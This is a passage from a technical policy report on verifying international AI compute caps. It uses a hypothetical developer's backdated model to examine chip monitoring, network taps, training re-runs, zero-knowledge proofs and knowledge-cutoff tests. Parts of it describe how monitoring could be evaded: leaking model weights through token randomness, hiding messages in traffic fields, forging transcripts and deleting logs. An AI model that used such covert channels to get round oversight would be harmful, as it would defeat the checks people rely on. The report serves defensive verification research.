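Nuclear inspectors have also had to check what a country produced before they arrived. In May 1992, in its first declaration of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams.

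IAEA inspectors wiped equipment at the plant with cloths and sent the particles to laboratories. Plutonium from a reactor includes plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separating plutonium from the fuel removes the americium that has already formed, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the separation took place. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

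e^(0.048*t*) − 1,

which is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium that it showed the inspectors also differed in composition from the waste that supposedly came from the same batch.

The laboratories had shown that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two sites it suspected of holding more waste. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 its operators unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors set some aside for measurement. The IAEA said this destroyed its chance of reconstructing the reactor's history.

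South Africa's audit went better, mainly because the government cooperated. A pilot plant there had produced highly enriched uranium from the late 1970s until 1990. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, and in March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. The government let inspectors visit sites on request, interview former staff and read the plant's old operating records.

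Enrichment sorts uranium into a product with more of the isotope uranium-235 and waste with less, but it does not create or destroy any. The inspectors could therefore check whether the uranium-235 that had entered the plant matched the amount that came out:

feed × its share of uranium-235 = product × its share + waste × its share

Small errors in the figure for how much uranium-235 is left in the waste matter a great deal. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, into a product that is 90 percent uranium-235. The plant has made 4.6 kilograms of product if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, but 5.7 kilograms if it actually contains 0.2 percent, so someone could have hidden more than a kilogram.

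South Africa's figures did not balance at first. The IAEA examined the records and measured material, and concluded in 1993 that the plant's likely output was consistent with the declared amount, given the uncertainties. It found no sign that the declaration was incomplete, but this did not prove that nothing was missing.

An audit of Larkfield's chips would be more like the South African case. A chip has no equivalent of americium. Once an operator clears its memory, nobody knows how to tell from the hardware which model it trained a year earlier. Inspectors would have to rely on checking whether the records balance. Larkfield would most likely hide a model in large, vague categories, such as idle chips and failed experiments. It could also delete its logs, much as North Korea unloaded its reactor. A treaty could discourage this by requiring developers to preserve their records from the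 day negotiations begin.

### Showing that nobody trained a new model

Inspectors could avoid much of this historical work by watching every large cluster after the cutoff. If none had trained a model above the cap, Heron would have to predate the cutoff, and inspectors could prove this without documents from 2027.

The idea of checking chips for forbidden training goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. (Chinchilla is a language model.) Shavit was concerned with catching illegal runs, and applying the method to false dates is an inference. It has four steps:

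1. Governments track advanced AI chips from the factory, so that they know who owns each one.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and records a hash of the copy. The timing has to be random, or the owner could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the recorded hashes.
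4. The owner has to explain each hash with a training transcript, a record of the data, code and settings that produced those weights.

A large run uses many chips, so inspectors need to examine only enough of them to be likely to find one that took part. Shavit calculates the number *s* that they must inspect in each period:

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − (*H*/(*aTC*)) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × *T*ₘ/*T*

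One row of Shavit's table concerns an owner with 100,000 H100s and a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| *H* | Compute that counts as a large run | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| *a* | FLOP per chip per day, at full speed | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| *C* | Chips the owner has | 100,000 |
| *f* | Copies that each chip records per day | 0.1 |
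| *T*ₘ | Days in each inspection period | 30 |
| *T* | Days that the run lasts | 365 |

The run needs about 115,000 chip-days, so 314 chips could finish it in a year. A randomly chosen chip has a 0.31 percent chance of being one of them. A chip that took part has a 95 percent chance of having recorded at least one copy in the past 30 days, so each inspection has about a 0.3 percent chance of finding the run. For a 90 percent chance of success, inspectors must examine 63 or 64 chips every 30 days, or 771 a year. (The table's caption gives *T* as 30 days, but its figures fit a run that lasts a year.)

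The owner could use fewer chips by stretching the run over more time, but inspectors would then have more chances to find each chip. Shavit calculates that stretching the run raises the chance of evasion by less than 5 percent.

The number of chips inspectors must examine grows quickly as the cap falls. The formula guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2*H*, because a copy from early in a run does not show that the owner went on to break the limit. To catch a run of Heron's size, inspectors would set *H* at 2.5 × 10^25 and examine about 305 of the 100,000 chips a year. To catch runs at the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would need to examine about 15,000.

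Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of about 10^25 FLOP across ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Under the same assumptions, watching for runs at the draft's limit would take about 4,600 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The scheme also has problems that more inspectors could not solve. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Software on a chip cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Once someone has trained an illegal model, they can copy it without leaving a trace.

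If chips had kept such records before the cutoff, honest developers could use them too. If a chip in Larkfield's cluster had sent a hash of part of Plover's weights to an outside server in November 2027, the hash would be good evidence that those weights existed by then.

### Network taps and signed hashes

More recent designs monitor the cables, so they work with existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that all traffic between an AI cluster and the outside world must pass through. The device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and demand the matching data, which the owner submits to a secure facility for checking.

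The device is meant to stop Larkfield from getting Heron out of the cluster unnoticed, but it does not stop Larkfield from training Heron inside. If Larkfield kept Heron there and used it to answer customers, the answers would pass through the device, and inspectors could re-run a sample to check whether the declared model gives the same answers.

Random checks are powerful here as well. If a fraction *q* of the owner's records are false, *k* random checks will find at least one of them with probability

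1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would succeed 96 percent of the time, however much traffic there was.

Rival governments would not trust each other's electronics, so the design avoids any processor that both sides must trust. Glass splitters divide the light in the fibre-optic cables, which lets the owner see exactly what goes to the inspectors. The device also overwrites unused fields in the traffic and releases it on a fixed schedule, because an owner could otherwise hide messages in those fields or in the timing.

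The largest remaining leak is through the AI's answers. A model generates words partly at random, and tiny differences between calculations make exact checks difficult, so an owner could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They hope to prevent most of this leakage by making the calculations exactly repeatable, which some developers have already achieved under fixed conditions.

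The device is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues say they have not yet validated it in practice. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

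These taps would also supply the signed hashes in the larger system that Cankaya proposes for rival states. The working paper is a draft published to attract criticism before anyone attacks the system in a laboratory. It argues that a developer's total training compute, or the split between training and serving customers, is too coarse to reveal secret work, and that inspectors need evidence of each job. The accounting for Heron and Plover has the same weakness, because the chips could run for the expected number of hours while working on a different model.

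All these methods cover only the period when they are running. If monitoring began in January 2028 and lapsed for three months in 2030, inspectors could no longer rule out that a model presented in 2031 was trained during the gap. Monitoring without gaps might be hard to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the United States and China declare their compute, inspectors count the chips, and all training takes place in audited clusters. The amount of monitoring needed rises as both countries acquire more chips, and in the paper's main example, the burden outweighs the benefit for one of them after about 19 months.

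### The first 120 days

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans large training runs as soon as it takes effect but gives states 120 days to list their chip clusters and gather them into declared sites. During that time, 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could perform

100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is enough compute to train eight models like Heron, or about 400 models at the draft's limit. All of them would be illegal, but inspectors who began their records on day 120 would have no evidence that the models were new.

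Scher and colleagues think that governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks. The biggest sites are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. The table combines their judgements with training times at 40 percent utilisation:

| H100s at one site | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to train Heron |
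|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 15 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 5 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1 month | 4 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 10 months | 40 years |

Training Heron within the 120 days would take more than 12,000 H100s, and a site that large would probably not stay hidden for long. A smaller hidden site could still exceed the draft's limit many times over. The danger grows as training becomes more efficient, and backslashN fears that clusters too small for inspectors to watch may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already.

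But finding a building does not show what its chips are doing. If satellite images identified a site with 100,000 H100s on the third day and inspectors arrived on the thirtieth, its owner would have had time to train two models like Heron.

Scher and colleagues also consider a faster timetable for the largest sites. States would declare and consolidate sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. A site with 100,000 chips could perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 10 days, not quite enough to train Heron. A site with 50,000 chips would have 40 days and could perform 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than enough. They add that a staged approach might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

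A treaty could instead require owners to switch off every cluster above a certain size at the cutoff and keep it off until inspectors had sealed or tapped it. Electricity meters could show that the chips were off, because a site with 100,000 busy H100s uses about 140 megawatts. The shutdown would be highly disruptive, since the same chips serve customers, and some services might be down for weeks.

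A register that closes at the cutoff would be an easier way to deal with backdating. Chip records would then matter mainly for developers who claimed to have missed the deadline in good faith.

Negotiators could also count the chips first and start the cap 120 days later. Inspectors would then be in place from the first day of the cap, but developers would have four more months to train large models legally.

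## Re-running parts of training to check a developer's account

Chip records can show that Larkfield's computers were busy in the autumn of 2027, but not that they were training Heron. To connect a model to a particular run, inspectors can ask for the training transcript, then repeat parts of the run and check whether they get the same result.

### What inspectors receive

Shavit divides a transcript into three parts:

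- the training data, in the order in which the model saw it
- the settings, including the rule for updating the weights and the random seed, a number from which the computer generates all the "random" choices in a run
- the checkpoints that the developer saved along the way

Many training methods also keep running averages of recent updates. The developer has to save these with each checkpoint, or nobody can resume the run properly from that point.

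Inspectors would repeat a few segments of the training run, each from one checkpoint to the next. Repeating the whole run would be impractical. For Heron, it would occupy 20,000 H100s for another 73 days and produce a second model far above the cap.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this method for settling disputes over who owns a model. A thief who stole only the final weights would have no checkpoints to show, and Jia and colleagues argued that faking them would take at least as much computing as training the model. Other researchers later found ways to forge the records these early schemes relied on.

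In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed tests for the harder case that a compute cap raises, in which the suspect is the developer itself. The developer knows exactly how the real run went and may spend more on a false account than the training originally cost.

### Comparing the weights

To check segment *i*, an inspector loads the checkpoint at its start, *W*ᵢ₋₁, and trains it on the data that the developer lists for that segment. The inspector then compares the result, *Ŵ*ᵢ, with the developer's next checkpoint, *W*ᵢ:

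error = ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ / [½ (‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖)]

The double bars mean straight-line distance over all the weights. The error is the distance between the two results, divided by the average distance the two runs moved from their shared starting point. The segment passes if the error is below a chosen tolerance, ε.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the segment starts at (0, 0), and the developer's next checkpoint is (3, 4), a distance of 5. If the inspector's run ends at (3.1, 4), it is 0.1 from the checkpoint, an error of about 2 percent of that distance. If the developer lied about the data and the inspector's run ends at (5, 0), it is about 4.5 from the checkpoint, an error of 89 percent.

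Even an honestly reported segment rarely gives an error of zero, because chips round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when a chip adds from left to right, since each 0.4 is rounded away. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, the answer is 101. The tolerance has to allow for such differences without accepting a falsely reported segment.

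Suppose Heron's transcript has 1,000 segments and 50 of them are false. An inspector who re-runs 60 segments at random has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. Re-running them would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit for a new model in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so the treaty would need to exempt the inspectors' computing.

Saving ten times as many checkpoints would make each segment a tenth as long and cut the compute the inspectors need to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. But each copy of Heron's 400 billion weights takes up 0.8 terabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints would take up 8,000 terabytes, even without the running averages.

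### What a checkpoint remembers

Choi and colleagues also wanted a test cheap enough to apply to every segment. They used a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a piece of text, and defined memorisation as

memorisation = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on this text.

A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. Each segment's text should therefore get its highest memorisation score at the checkpoint that immediately follows. In an honest transcript, the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

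| Text from | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 | Checkpoint 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 4 | **0.09** | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Segment 5 | 0.00 | **0.09** | 0.05 |
| Segment 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.09** |

If Larkfield made up checkpoint 5 without training on segment 5, the high score in the middle of the table would be missing.

The main experiments used the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. Choi and colleagues trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia's developers had published the exact order of the training data. The pattern appeared in both families. It became faint near the end of training in the smallest Pythia model but stayed clear in the largest, which is encouraging for testing much bigger models.

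A related test estimates the largest share of a segment that the developer could have skipped. An inspector measures how much each text's memorisation score rose during the segment, then finds the cutoff that a tenth of the held-out texts fall below. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should also fall below the cutoff. If only 1 percent of the segment's texts fall below it, the developer could have skipped at most about 10 percent of the segment.

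These tests add about 1.3 percent to the computing used for training. For each segment, the inspector measures the loss on 1 percent of its text at two checkpoints, and on equally large samples of held-out text and of text from the rest of the run. That amounts to 4 percent of the data, and measuring a loss takes about a third as much computing as training on the same text. The 1.3 percent does not include re-running any of the training.

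The memory tests cannot reveal training data that the developer left out of the transcript, because the inspector does not know which texts to test. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to a single segment, either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent more computer code, and the memory test did not detect it. However, the weights had changed more than usual in that segment, which marked it as suspicious, and re-running it exposed the addition.

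### Tying the run to its data

A developer with enough time might look for a different dataset that seems to lead to the same weights. To make this harder, Choi and colleagues have the developer calculate the random seed from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*)

*H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the items in the dataset, and ∘ means joining them end to end. The developer chooses *r*, a short random number, so it can run the same data more than once. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

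If Larkfield later changed one letter in one document, the seed would change, and so would the starting weights and the order of the documents. Larkfield's saved checkpoints would then no longer match a re-run. But a developer has to adopt this rule before the run starts, so it cannot help with a model trained in 2027 using an ordinary seed.

### Gaps in the tests

Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure. The tests can miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments. Inspectors also need access to the developer's data, code and weights, and hardware that can reproduce the training.

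The tests do not cover reinforcement learning, because its training data consists of the model's own attempts at tasks, and nobody can fix the order of those attempts in advance. If Larkfield used a fifth of Heron's compute for reinforcement learning, 10^25 FLOP would go unchecked, which is ten times the draft's limit for a whole model.

Shavit suggests protecting the developer's secrets by re-running segments on a small, isolated cluster of chips that both sides trust. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing how it will be examined.

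*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining partial re-running with power meters to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing in a data centre. It lists as unsolved the problem of data and code designed to fool a partial re-run.

### Larger and cheaper versions

Later systems address some of these weaknesses. *Training Witnesses* covers models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The system records every update in a signed chain of hashes and repeats about 1 percent of the updates during training. In tests with two GPUs, it made training at most 19 percent longer and increased memory use by at most 11 percent. It was much better than the tests by Choi and colleagues at finding undeclared data. However, part of the system is a sealed program on the developer's own computer, and the practical version assumes that the developer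 cannot tamper with that program, although a government might well be able to.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a company pays someone else to post-train a model. It compares gradients, the directions in which the training data pushes the weights, and sets the tolerance by running honest training on different kinds of GPU. The checks add 14.3 percent to the computing. With fixed settings, they wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest segments. They caught every attack tested, including one that had got past the tests by Choi and colleagues and other earlier methods in at least one setting each.

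Nobody has demonstrated these methods on anything close to Heron's scale. At six operations per weight per token, the GPT-2 run used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and Heron used almost eight million times as much. The largest model in *Training Witnesses* has about 1/200 as many weights as Heron.

### An honest record of a late run

Even a perfect version of these tests would show only how a model was trained, not when. If Larkfield trained Heron in July 2028 from a recipe it had prepared in 2027, it could give inspectors the true transcript and change only the dates in the logs. Every segment would re-run correctly, each checkpoint would show memorization of the right text, and the seed would match the data, so the inspectors could not tell whether the training took place before the cutoff.

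None of these researchers discusses backdating, so this conclusion is an inference from how the tests work. Jia and colleagues' original definition of a forgery supports the inference, because it includes only methods that use fewer resources than training the model. A developer who does all the training after the cutoff has not forged anything by that definition.

Some details of a transcript could set an earliest date. If a re-run reproduced the checkpoints exactly on a chip first sold in 2028, but not on any older chip, Larkfield could not have trained Heron in 2027. A treaty could also require developers to include an unpredictable public number in the seed, such as a lottery result, which would prove that the run began after the draw. But a developer who claims the exemption needs to prove a latest date, and neither method can do that.

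A transcript is still useful for measuring compute. Once inspectors have checked it, they no longer have to rely on the developer's figure for the size of the run, and can compare the verified total with chip and power records.

### Dating the checkpoints as the run proceeds

A transcript becomes much better evidence of age if the developer timestamps hashes of its checkpoints during training. Jia and colleagues suggested timestamping the finished transcript or publishing it in a public ledger, so that nobody could copy it and claim to have had it first. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, goes further by having the scientist record a combined hash of the checkpoints after each pass through the data. A random number generated only afterward determines which segments a checker will re-run.

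Suppose Larkfield had deposited hashes of Plover's checkpoints on 1 and 2 November 2027. A year later, it shows inspectors both checkpoints, and the inspectors re-run the training from the first to the second. If the result matches the second checkpoint, the two are almost certainly consecutive stages of a real run, and both existed by the dates their hashes were deposited. Larkfield could not do the same for Heron, because it would have needed Heron's half-trained weights in November 2027, and the only practical way to get them was to train the model.

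For a model finished before the cutoff, a timestamp on the final weights would be enough. The earlier timestamps matter if the cutoff falls in the middle of a run, and they also help check how fast the model was trained. If two deposits are a day apart but the training between them would take Larkfield's declared chips a week, Larkfield either has undeclared chips or deposited the first checkpoint late.

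How often a developer should make deposits depends on how much later training the treaty allows. Plover's pre-training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 86 days, or about 3.5 × 10^23 a day. Suppose Larkfield missed the final deadline and could date only an earlier checkpoint. Under the draft's limit on post-training, it could count at most 10^23 FLOP of the remaining work as permitted later training. To be sure of keeping the finished model, it would have needed a deposit about every seven hours.

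*SciCheck* saves storage by letting the scientist delete every segment that the checker does not choose. A developer under a compute cap should not do this, because a dispute about a model's age may start years later, and inspectors may then want to examine other segments. If storing every segment costs too much, inspectors could re-run the chosen segments during training and have the results timestamped.

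Shavit also proposes that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, so that they cannot tailor those choices to fit the final weights. But a timestamp on this commitment alone would not show when the training run took place.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, Larkfield could use one to prove that it followed a declared training procedure without showing anyone its data, weights or model design.

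Until recently, this looked hopeless for large models. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would multiply the computing it needs by roughly 500,000. At that rate, training Heron and producing the proof would take the same 20,000 H100s about 100,000 years.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a much cheaper design:

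1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. An inspector picks random items from the dataset, and the developer proves that it can perform one training step on them as declared.
3. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step. Separate devices hash the traffic between machines.
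4. The inspector picks steps at random. The developer repeats the calculations for those steps and produces a proof that they follow the declared procedure and match the earlier hashes.

The proofs check only a sample of the numbers in each calculation. If 1 percent of those numbers are wrong, a random sample of 4,605 has about a 1 in 10^20 chance (0.99^4605) of missing every error. Each proof can also include a running total of the FLOP used so far and fail if the total exceeds a declared maximum, so the method could enforce a compute cap directly.

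Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the extra cost for a model with 405 billion weights, about the size of Heron:

| Change to training | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Making every calculation exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing recent weights | Less than 0.1% |
| Total | About 2–10% |

This total does not include producing the proofs, which they expect to cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget. The cost is that low only because inspectors would challenge few steps. At the speed they assume, proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours. Much of the saving over the earlier estimate therefore comes from proving less of the training run. The rest comes from a new way to directly check the rounded arithmetic that GPUs perform. Older systems first had to translate it into exact whole numbers.

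All these figures are estimates for a system that does not exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 problems to solve first. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of each training step that works out how to change the weights. Nobody has done this for a whole language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use, and failure would force a redesign. In *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a Manifund request for money to continue the work, one of the researchers says the most likely bad outcome is that no method proves both secure and affordable.

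*zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for models with up to 13 billion weights by timing individual operations and adding them up. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a less computationally demanding proof that a registered checkpoint reaches a claimed score on examples an auditor chooses. The computation required does not grow with the length of training, but inspectors could not learn from the proof how much compute the developer had used.

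The June 2026 design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many leading models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, including DeepSeek-V3, which a cap would probably have to exempt. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres.

It also cannot date a run that has already finished, because the developer has to publish the first hash before training and the others during it, while outside devices record the traffic. If Larkfield trained a model in 2027 without these measures, it could create such a record only by training the model again, and the new hashes would carry the dates of the second run.

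Three years from June 2026 is mid-2029, well after the 2028 cutoff in the Heron example. But once the system worked, a treaty could require a proof for every large new run. An inspector who found a powerful model with no proof would then only need to check whether it was on the closed register of old models.

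## Training data and a model's knowledge as clues to its age

Models trained before the cutoff won't have proofs like these, but inspectors can still examine the developer's training text and what the model learned from it. Either can expose a false date, though a developer who expects the examination can prepare for it.

### What a dated snapshot proves

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of billions of web pages every month or two. Other groups clean these snapshots and publish the results. FineWeb, for example, combines 96 snapshots into 15 trillion tokens of English text from 2013 to 2025, according to *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026).

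A dated snapshot proves that its text existed by that date, but it doesn't prove that any model existed by then. Larkfield could save text in 2027 and train Heron on it in 2028.

Some researchers openly train new models on old text. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve models, each trained on web pages collected up to a chosen year between 2013 and 2024. The researchers wanted to test financial forecasts with models whose training data could not have included the outcome. The text used to train the model with the 2013 cutoff is more than ten years older than the model itself.

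A snapshot's date is also a poor guide to the age of its text. As Yan and colleagues point out, a page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s. If a model has knowledge of a page in a December 2027 snapshot, it may have been trained on a much older copy. Inspectors should set a model's earliest possible date by the events a text describes, not by the snapshot's date.

A data list becomes more useful when a developer binds it to a registered model. Suppose that on 10 December 2027 Larkfield deposits one root hash covering Plover's pre-trained weights and the list of its training data. The hash of the weights alone proves that Plover existed by that date, and the list can't prove an earlier one. But the list commits Larkfield to an account of the data before any dispute begins. If the newest text on the list is from 5 December, and a re-run confirms that Plover trained on that text, pre-training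 must have ended between 5 and 10 December. If the version on sale a year later can describe a flood in March 2028, it has had training that the list doesn't cover, and Larkfield has to explain how much.

Larkfield could have paired Plover with another model's data list, so inspectors would still have to re-run part of the training.

### Matching a model to old versions of Wikipedia

Developers often state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) developed a way to estimate this date without seeing the data. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. A model trained on the 2020 version of an article should predict that version better than the versions from 2017 or 2023.

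Their measure was perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well:

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*]

Each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the perplexity is 8, as if the model had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Cheng and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of perplexities among each month's articles and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff.

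The method worked well for models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Those models fit the March 2020 articles best. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model fit the mid-2019 articles best, nearly four years too early.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data to find out why. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Most came from web snapshots, which pick up old copies of articles on other sites. The software developers used to remove duplicates missed many copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. The Pile's date was easy to detect partly because its makers had included the 2020 Wikipedia three times. A version of the Pythia model trained without the repeats fit an earlier date.

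An inspector using this method could therefore date a model's data years too early even if nobody had tried to hide anything. News articles gave a better result because they have no older versions to distort the estimate. On *New York Times* articles grouped by month of publication, perplexity rose in early 2020 for the models whose web data ended then.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses a simpler probe. It gives the model two historical dates, then a line that starts with today's day and month, and the model fills in the year. Larkfield could probably change that answer with very little extra training.

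### Asking about dated events

Inspectors can also quiz a model about the news. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then selected by hand 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict. They used the same AI model to score the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical method to look for dates when a tested model's average score suddenly dropped.

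| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

A model's own answer is no use for dating it. The measured dates are better, but several models have more than one. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may reflect separate stages of training. But models from nine developers show a drop in February 2023, so that may be only part of the explanation. The questions, or the web data that all these developers use, may have changed around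 then.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with 9,000 multiple-choice questions on financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit each model's monthly scores with a line that starts level, slopes down and then levels off. The measured cutoff is the first month at the lower level. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much the cutoff varied.

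| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Middle 90% of resampled dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March – June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | March – June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 – April 2025 |
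| Qwen3.5-122B | February 2026 | None | December 2025 | February 2025 – January 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | None | April 2025 | February – July 2025 |

A model with no data after 30 April should reach the lower level in May, so GPT-6 Astra's measured cutoff is a month later than its stated cutoff implies. GPT-5.6 Sol's is three months later than implied, although resampling gave dates as early as March. The two Qwen models are from the same family and were released eight days apart, but their measured cutoffs differ by eight months. Li and colleagues found no drop for the smallest model in that family.

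Developers also mean different things by a cutoff. Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge is reliable up to February 2025 and that its training data runs to July 2025. The questions yielded the February date, so an inspector relying on them would have missed five months of data. The last months of training data are probably hard to detect in general, because people keep writing about an event for years and a snapshot taken soon afterwards contains little about it.

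In the table, the gap between knowledge cutoff and release ranges from one to ten months, and for GPT-OSS-120B it was almost two years. Heron would be released in September 2028 with a knowledge cutoff of October 2027, a gap of eleven months. Customers would find that slightly dated but not strange, so Larkfield would not need an excuse.

### When a model knows too much

Ignorance of recent events proves little, but if Heron can describe several unpredictable ones from spring 2028, Larkfield's story about November 2027 is false.

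Even limited knowledge can be a useful clue to a model's age. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 37 percent of the questions about January 2025 correctly, and guessing would give 25 percent. Someone guessing at 200 such questions would get at least 37 percent (74) right only about once in ten thousand tries.

This calculation assumes that the wrong answers look as plausible as the right one. To check, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four older Qwen2.5 models, whose average scores were generally close to 25 percent. Inspectors could do the same with a model that many people had downloaded before the cutoff. If Heron did far better than the old model on questions about 2028 but no better on questions about 2027, skill at guessing would be unlikely to explain the difference.

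A few correct answers to open questions would prove less. One model that Pęzik and colleagues tested got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, because of guesses and scoring errors.

Inspectors also have to test the weights alone, because a chatbot with old weights can still give recent facts. It can look up yesterday's news if it is connected to the web, and a company can add recent facts to the hidden instructions that accompany every question.

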